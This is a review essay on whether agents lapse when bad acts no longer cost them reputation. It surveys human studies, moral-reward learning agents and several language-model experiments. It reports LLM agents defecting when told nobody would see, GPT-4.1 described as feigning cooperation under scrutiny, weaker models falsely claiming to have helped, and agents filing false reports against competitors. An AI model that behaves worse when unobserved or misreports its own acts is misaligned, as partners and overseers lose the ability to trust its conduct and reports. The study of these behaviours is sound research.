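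Reputation may still be part of the reason. Abeler and colleagues found that their data fit best if people want both to be honest and to look honest. A participant who reports the highest number invites suspicion even if the roll was genuine, so some people may avoid reporting it. The studies therefore show that people forgo easy gains when nobody can catch them, but they don't rule out concern for what others think as a motive.

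People do less well on generosity. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, who has no say. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than 100 papers and found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average, and that about 36 per cent of them gave nothing. Keeping money that the experimenter handed over is a milder act than stealing, so these people might not use the ring as the shepherd did.

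*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined results from 117 papers and found a correlation of only 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously or cooperatively. By this measure, observation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If reputation were people's only motive, the effect should have been large. It was larger when real observers were present and when decisions had real consequences, so the average probably understates the importance of reputation in everyday life.

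The closest research to the case of a well-regarded agent that lapses is on moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed than they would have otherwise. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined more than 100 experiments and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations when somebody had watched the good deed and little more than 0.1 when nobody had.

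This pattern fits the idea that people with a good reputation feel free to use some of it up by behaving worse. People lapsed noticeably when others had seen their earlier good behaviour, but hardly at all when they had only their own conscience to satisfy. This is some of the best evidence that people sometimes behave as the argument predicts. However, most of the experiments involved small stakes and a single later choice, so they do not show whether people's standards keep falling.

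### Agents with moral rewards of their own

Designers can give artificial agents a motive that does not depend on being seen. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents that received only moral rewards learned alongside selfish ones. A utilitarian agent's reward was the total payoff of both players. A norm-following agent received a penalty of 5 whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. A kind agent received a reward of 5 whenever it cooperated, and an equality-minded agent received a larger reward the closer the two payoffs were.

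In the prisoner's dilemma, the first three of these had stopped defecting by the end of training, although the agents had no reputations to protect. In every run, they cooperated with each other and selfish partners exploited them. The equality-minded agent protected itself by defecting against selfish partners, but it also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate as well.

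An agent with only moral motives can fail to protect itself because it has no reason to. The norm-following agent could defect without penalty against a partner that had just defected, but its reward did not include its own payoff, so it gained nothing by defending itself.

Such agents were never tempted, because their rewards did not include what they could gain by defecting. An agent that cares about its own payoff as well may still lapse if its moral motive is too weak. The intrinsic reward that Anastassacos and colleagues used gives an idea of how strong the motive must be. Suppose an agent gives a weight *w* to what it would earn against a copy of itself and 1 − *w* to its actual payoff. Helping costs it *c* in the real game, but two copies that both help earn *b* − *c* each instead of nothing. An agent that treats all partners alike therefore does better by helping if

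$$w(b-c) > (1-w)c, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{c}{b}$$

The same threshold applies to the chance that a partner knows an agent's reputation. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, an agent that gives the imagined game a weight above 0.4 will help even if nobody finds out.

A weaker motive still makes reputation's job easier. If a good reputation is worth *qb*, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model, the agent helps when

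$$q > \frac{c/b - w}{1-w}$$

If an agent gives its moral motive a weight of 0.2, partners need to know its reputation only 25 per cent of the time for it to behave well, compared with 40 per cent for a purely selfish agent. With a weight of 0.3, about 14 per cent is enough. Even a modest moral motive can therefore lead an agent to behave well in many situations where a purely selfish one would not.

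Learning agents may not behave as this calculation predicts. Orzan and colleagues gave the imagined game a weight of 0.9, far above the one-third that their payoffs require. Without reputation, their simple learners still cooperated only about half the time, even when they knew exactly which game they were playing. A reward large enough to make an agent cooperate when it can work out the consequences may be too noisy for one that learns by trial and error.

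### Whether reputation weakens other motives

Rewarding people for good conduct, or fining them for bad conduct, can make them less willing to behave well for its own sake. In the best-known example, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After six centres introduced a small fine, more parents came late, and they went on doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

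A reputation system could have a similar effect if agents came to think that accepting a lower score made a bad act permissible. An agent at the reputation ceiling would then lose nothing by acting badly, and might see no other reason to hold back. But disapproval, unlike a fine, shows people that others consider the act wrong, so it may strengthen a moral motive where a fine would replace it. The day-care study can't show which effect is larger.

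Simulations with intrinsic rewards do not settle the question either. When Orzan and colleagues combined reputation with intrinsic rewards, cooperation was slightly higher than with either alone. But their agents added the intrinsic reward, an imagined payoff, to the real one, so reputation could not weaken the intrinsic motive.

Reputation could also erode moral motives more slowly, by making them unnecessary. As long as every act affects reputation, agents with a conscience do no better than patient selfish ones, so their numbers may dwindle by chance. Nobody would notice the loss until bad acts stopped damaging reputation and the remaining agents had no other reason to behave well.

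### Which agents would lapse

The four premises hold together for some kinds of agent and come apart for others:

| Kind of agent | Do its standards move towards what pays? | Is reputation its only restraint? | Likely conduct where reputation does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, selfish and well informed | Yes | Yes, unless others can punish it | Lapses to about the edge of the responsive range |
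| Selfish trial-and-error learner | Towards what has paid so far | Yes, unless others can punish it | Lapses, possibly well beyond the edge |
| Programmed to adjust by a fixed rule | Only if the rule says so | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Trained only on moral rewards | No | No | Does not lapse, but selfish partners may exploit it |
| Human | Partly | For some people more than others | Often lapses somewhat, but passes up much of the possible gain |

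A society's standards can also fall without any agent lowering its own. In the society with weights of 0.03 and 0.01, an agent that never steals earns about 1 unit less per iteration than one that has reached the ceiling and then lapsed to the most profitable level, or about 1,500 units less over 1,500 iterations. If owners regularly replace poorer agents with copies of richer ones, the agents that never steal will disappear.

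## Language-model agents in public and in private

Language models don't clearly belong to any one of these kinds of agent. They pick up habits from human writing and from training that rewards helpful answers, but whoever deploys one can also give it a selfish goal in a single line of text. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the models behave worse when bad acts won't hurt their reputation. These experiments are easy to run because researchers can change who a model is told is watching by editing a sentence in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts.

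### Telling a model that its choice will go on record

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested a language model in public and in private with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The model saw its opponent's public score, from −5 to +5, and the recent moves behind that score. In half of the 1,000 trials, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and that its own score would rise by 1 if it cooperated and fall by 1 if it defected. In the other half, they told it that its choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

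Jung and colleagues tested five small open-weight models. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and two were instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly. The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choice would go on record than when it would not. For the instruction-tuned models, the difference was only 3.9 points, which could be due to chance with so few trials.

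Reasoning models and instruction-tuned models both responded much more to the opponent's record than to the prospect of having one themselves. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with opponents in the top range of scores (+3 to +5) than with those in the bottom range (−5 to −3), and instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often.

These responses roughly indicate how much a good reputation would be worth in a society of such models. An agent that defects instead of cooperating ends up with a score 2 points lower. If reasoning models respond equally to each point, every later partner is then about 13 percentage points less likely to cooperate. This lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 to 0.5 points per encounter, while the defection gained it 1 or 2, so defecting becomes a net loss after two to five more encounters.

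In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so doesn't harm their own reputation. That would be worrying, because a perfect reputation would then be a disadvantage. But with eleven scores and two conditions, each model had at most about 45 trials per combination, too few to establish a small difference between neighbouring scores.

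Models may also undervalue their reputation because they don't look ahead. In a separate 30-round game, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often considered only the current round. It calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting is always better. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how the opponent will respond in later rounds.

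Jung and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total. With it, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model. The paper's conclusion describes the reminder as being about future reputations, but the prompt didn't mention reputation.

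### Contributions that everyone can see

In the single-round game, the promised future opponents never appeared. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did meet again. Agents played in groups of ten for ten rounds, each starting with 10 tokens. Each round, every agent chose what share of its wealth to put into a common pool, which the experimenters tripled and divided equally. An agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed, so one that cared only about the current round would contribute nothing.

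Hu and colleagues ran 108 games with 972 language-model agents, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Agents saw what each member had contributed in half of the games and only the group's average in the other half. Some groups also included one or two programmed agents that always contributed everything.

Without programmed agents or visible contributions, agents gave about 55 per cent of their wealth at first and about 3 percentage points less in each later round. Giving stayed almost level across rounds when individual contributions were visible, and also when an anonymous game included one programmed agent.

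However, visibility let each agent see what the others did, as well as letting them see what it did. An agent that sees some members giving generously may follow their example even if nobody can see its own contribution. Reputation could also have little effect in this game, because an agent could not withhold from a free rider without withholding from the whole group. A version that showed an agent everyone else's contributions but hid its own from them would separate the effect of example from that of reputation.

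After the tenth round, Hu and colleagues had each agent play one more game with nine strangers, none of them programmed agents, and no record of past contributions. The agent kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier rounds. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave generously, but GPT-4.1 gave very little in most conditions. Overall, agents from groups with generous programmed members did not contribute significantly more than other agents.

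Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm. They describe GPT-4.1 as a chameleon that feigned cooperation while others were watching. The data support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-4.1 gave little in a one-off game with strangers. That game removed the familiar partners, the record and the prospect of later rounds at once, so it can't show which of these had kept GPT-4.1 contributing. An agent that gives openly to encourage others to give would also stop when there are no more rounds.

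The evidence for a mask is even weaker in the condition that suggested it. When contributions were visible and the group had two programmed agents, GPT-4.1 gave more than it predicted the others would give. Hu and colleagues interpret this as altruism feigned for an audience. But after these same games, GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more in the final game than expected from the other effects. If it had been pretending, it should have stopped in that game. Hu and colleagues write in one passage that the mask persisted and in another that GPT-4.1 returned to self-interest as soon as the scrutiny ended, which makes their explanation hard to test because it fits both outcomes.

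### Societies with the reputation system removed

In *A Reputation System for Large Language Model-based Multi-agent Systems*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a society of language-model agents with and without a reputation system. The 20 agents, running GPT-4o mini, played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and invested money with one another. Under the reputation system, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner after each encounter and scored it from −1 to 1. It could gossip about the partner, and it used its assessments to choose whom to deal with again. It also wrote an assessment of itself as others might see it.

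The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds:

| What the society had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip made little difference as long as agents kept assessments of their own. Without those assessments, cooperation fell by more than half. (The text of the paper gives "below 20%" for both societies without reputations, but this is true only of the society that had neither.)

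Agents no longer fearing a bad reputation is only one possible reason for the fall. Without assessments, agents also find it harder to avoid cheats, so those willing to cooperate may stop after repeated losses. They also no longer write about how others see them, which might improve their behaviour by itself.

About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was favourable. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, which is more often negative. A cheat has less to fear when agents mostly pass on praise, because its future partners are less likely to hear about the cheating.

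*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* isolates the effect of reputation better, because its agents chose their actions in the same way with and without gossip. They played a donation game in which no two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor. The prompt gave each agent the goal of serving its own long-term interest. Without gossip, only the donor and the recipient knew whether the donor had helped. With gossip, the recipient published a comment on the donor, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. In a game with no announced end, the eight models helped this often:

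| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Six of the eight models never helped when word of a refusal could not spread. The lower figures in the last column are uncertain because there were only five runs and, judging by the scores, each agent was a donor only four times per run. The difference between the two columns is too large for this uncertainty to matter.

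The reasoning models responded to the other conditions that make a reputation valuable. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as backward induction predicts, whereas some chat models went on helping. The reasoning models helped more when the prompt gave future payoffs a higher value. In their written reflections, agents that helped mentioned their reputation and the help it would bring them, while those that refused mentioned the immediate loss and that the recipient couldn't repay them.

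Gossip still worked when some of it was false. In one test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, they ended up poorer than the agents they slandered, because those agents compared the gossip with their own experience. In another test, donors could report on their own acts. The strong reasoning models mostly helped and reported honestly. Weaker ones sometimes refused to help and falsely claimed that they had, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run.

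A reputation system does not guarantee cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of a population survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those running Gemini 1.5. All the agents had information about one another's past conduct, so the experiment compares models but does not show what reputation adds. The changes may also come from a bias in how new agents write their strategies rather than from the success of the old ones. *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, by Horibe and Toyokawa, follows up on these differences by studying how varied strategies and cooperation develop in the same kind of game.

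Other arrangements may work better than reputation. *CoopEval* compares four: repeating the game with the same partner, showing new partners an agent's past play (reputation), letting a mediator act for the players, and letting players sign contracts that attach payments to their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that the four differed sharply in practice, although all have strong support in theory. A contract can penalise a bad act even if no future partner hears of it, but somebody has to verify the act and enforce the payment.

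### Separating agents from their records

A reputation also stops working when others can't tell whose it is. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested this on much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions where it could divide ten points between two candidates or keep some for itself.

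Most models favoured familiar members of their own group even when Chen hid the group labels, because they recognised the names. When Chen gave the same candidates new names, this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.6 points to 0.1. The agents still had the whole history but could no longer connect it to the candidates, so a generous agent loses the benefit of its record when its name changes.

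When the labels were visible, new names made little difference for most models. The agents then treated a stranger with no record according to how its group had behaved, as in the earlier simulations of shared reputation.

The more capable models gave priority to the individual's record when they had one. Chen wrote histories in which each group favoured its own members, and then altered them so that the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. The table shows how many more points the agent gave to the candidate from its own group, with labels hidden:

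| Model | Each group favours its own | Same, but with a stingy insider and a generous outsider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | −4.0 |

The 11 stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest preferred the stingy insider. Individual reputation should therefore be a stronger incentive among capable models, because partners are less likely to judge an agent by its group's record instead of its own.

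These models also penalized only the offender for a bad act. When the history showed a group member cheating in a tournament, that member's share fell to zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. On nearly all the models, uninvolved members of its group gained or lost less than 1 point. By contrast, participants in *The AI Double Standard* thought less of chatbots in general after one behaved badly.

Whether an offender could recover depended on what it had done. On GPT-5.6 Terra, an agent that cheated but shared the prize with the group received 5.6 points instead of none. But at least on the strong models, agents that had persecuted a member of their own group for five rounds still received almost nothing from their victim 15 rounds later, even if they had apologised or returned the points.

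Chen's experiments measure how agents treat others with good or bad records, but not whether an agent behaves differently when its own acts are recorded. After ten rounds of shared history, agents on most models kept fewer than 3 of their 10 points, although no later round depended on the decision. They may have been generous without a reputational motive, or they may have assumed that others would see the result, as in the earlier rounds.

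### Whether the wording creates the effect

Besides removing a consequence of defecting, a prompt that promises anonymity may lead a language model to play a selfish character, because its training data includes many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. The model would then defect to fit the role, without weighing its reputation at all.

The public notice in the experiment by Jung and colleagues has a related flaw. It listed a score of +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, which labels cooperation as the good choice. The private notice had no such label, so the label rather than the audience may explain part of the 11.6-point difference. A fairer test would describe the same scoring rule in both prompts and change only whether future opponents see the score.

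Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. In a version of Chen's task where agents could not keep any points, more than half of the replies gave everything to one candidate. When Chen deleted the words "you receive nothing either way", the share fell to a quarter. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every wording on nine stronger models. Results from a small model with a single prompt, such as those of Jung and colleagues, therefore deserve less confidence than results that hold across several wordings.

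The objection is weaker against the gossip experiment, where the effect was far larger and appeared in all eight models. Some evidence also suggests that models respond to what they observe and don't only repeat their training data. When Chen showed agents a history in which their own group favoured the other one, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group too. A model that was only repeating textbook findings about group loyalty would have favoured its own group.

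An agent that turns selfish when it reads that nobody is watching still harms its partners, even if the wording cued it to play a role. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the agent is responding to incentives, its designers need to make bad acts more visible, but if it is responding to a phrase, they may only need to change the phrase or train the model to ignore it.

### Selfishness on instruction

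Refusing to give points in a game is also weak evidence of unethical behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gave its agents a self-interested objective, and Jung and colleagues asked players in their basic prompt to maximise their total score. A model that defects under such instructions is doing what the user asked, and it harms no one outside the game. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, some agents filed false reports against competitors, which is closer to what people mean by unethical behaviour.

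The experiments show that reputation can restrain an agent with a selfish goal, and that the restraint often disappears when other agents can't find out what it did. They don't show that language models are selfish by default, but the finding matters in practice because people will give their agents selfish goals, such as getting the best price or winning the most customers.

Differences in instructions may also explain why studies disagree about how models behave when their actions can't affect future interactions. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave generously to strangers in the final game run by Hu and colleagues, and most of Chen's agents kept little for themselves. The games also differ in their payoffs and in what agents know about each other, so no single figure describes how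 ethical a model is when its reputation is not at stake.

A more convincing test would give an agent a legitimate task, an opportunity to cheat a customer, and clear instructions not to cheat. The researchers would vary only whether other customers could find out. If the agent cheated more when other customers could not find out, it would be breaking a rule for its own benefit. This would resemble the thefts in the simulation by Hegde and colleagues more closely than withholding points does.

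### Newer models and the reputation ceiling

Apart from those in Chen's study, the models these researchers name date from 2025 or earlier. The five that Jung and colleagues tested were small even for that time, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output).

Reasoning models followed the reputational incentive more closely than other models in both the single-round game and the gossip experiment. This is an extrapolation, but if the trend continued, today's models would cooperate more reliably when reputation rewards it and defect more reliably when it doesn't.

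Chen's results suggest that the trend may not continue. In societies that formed without a scripted history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly between the candidates in 590 of 592 replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. An agent that treats everyone equally gives its partners little reason to build a good record, so reputation would be a weak incentive in a society of such agents.

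Astra's fairness also depended on what it had seen. When its history showed each group favouring its own members, Astra gave 5.6 more points to the candidate from its own group. When the history showed only Astra's own past choices from that script, the difference was 0.2, so it was mainly copying others. A society of such agents could stay fair if it started out fair, but it could also get stuck in bad habits. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own.

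Standards can also fall through imitation, which the argument about reputation leaves out. If a few agents find that they can behave badly without losing reputation, others that imitate them may do the same without having worked out that it is safe.

None of these experiments reproduces a reputation ceiling, because they compare agents with a record to agents without one. Researchers could adapt the single-round game by showing a model its own score, capping that score at +5, and letting the model play several more rounds with partners who see the score. At the cap, one defection would lower the score to +4, and the next cooperative act would restore it. At a score of 0, the same two acts would leave the model 2 points lower than cooperating twice. If Hegde and colleagues are right about well-regarded agents, a model with a selfish goal should defect more often at +5 than at 0.
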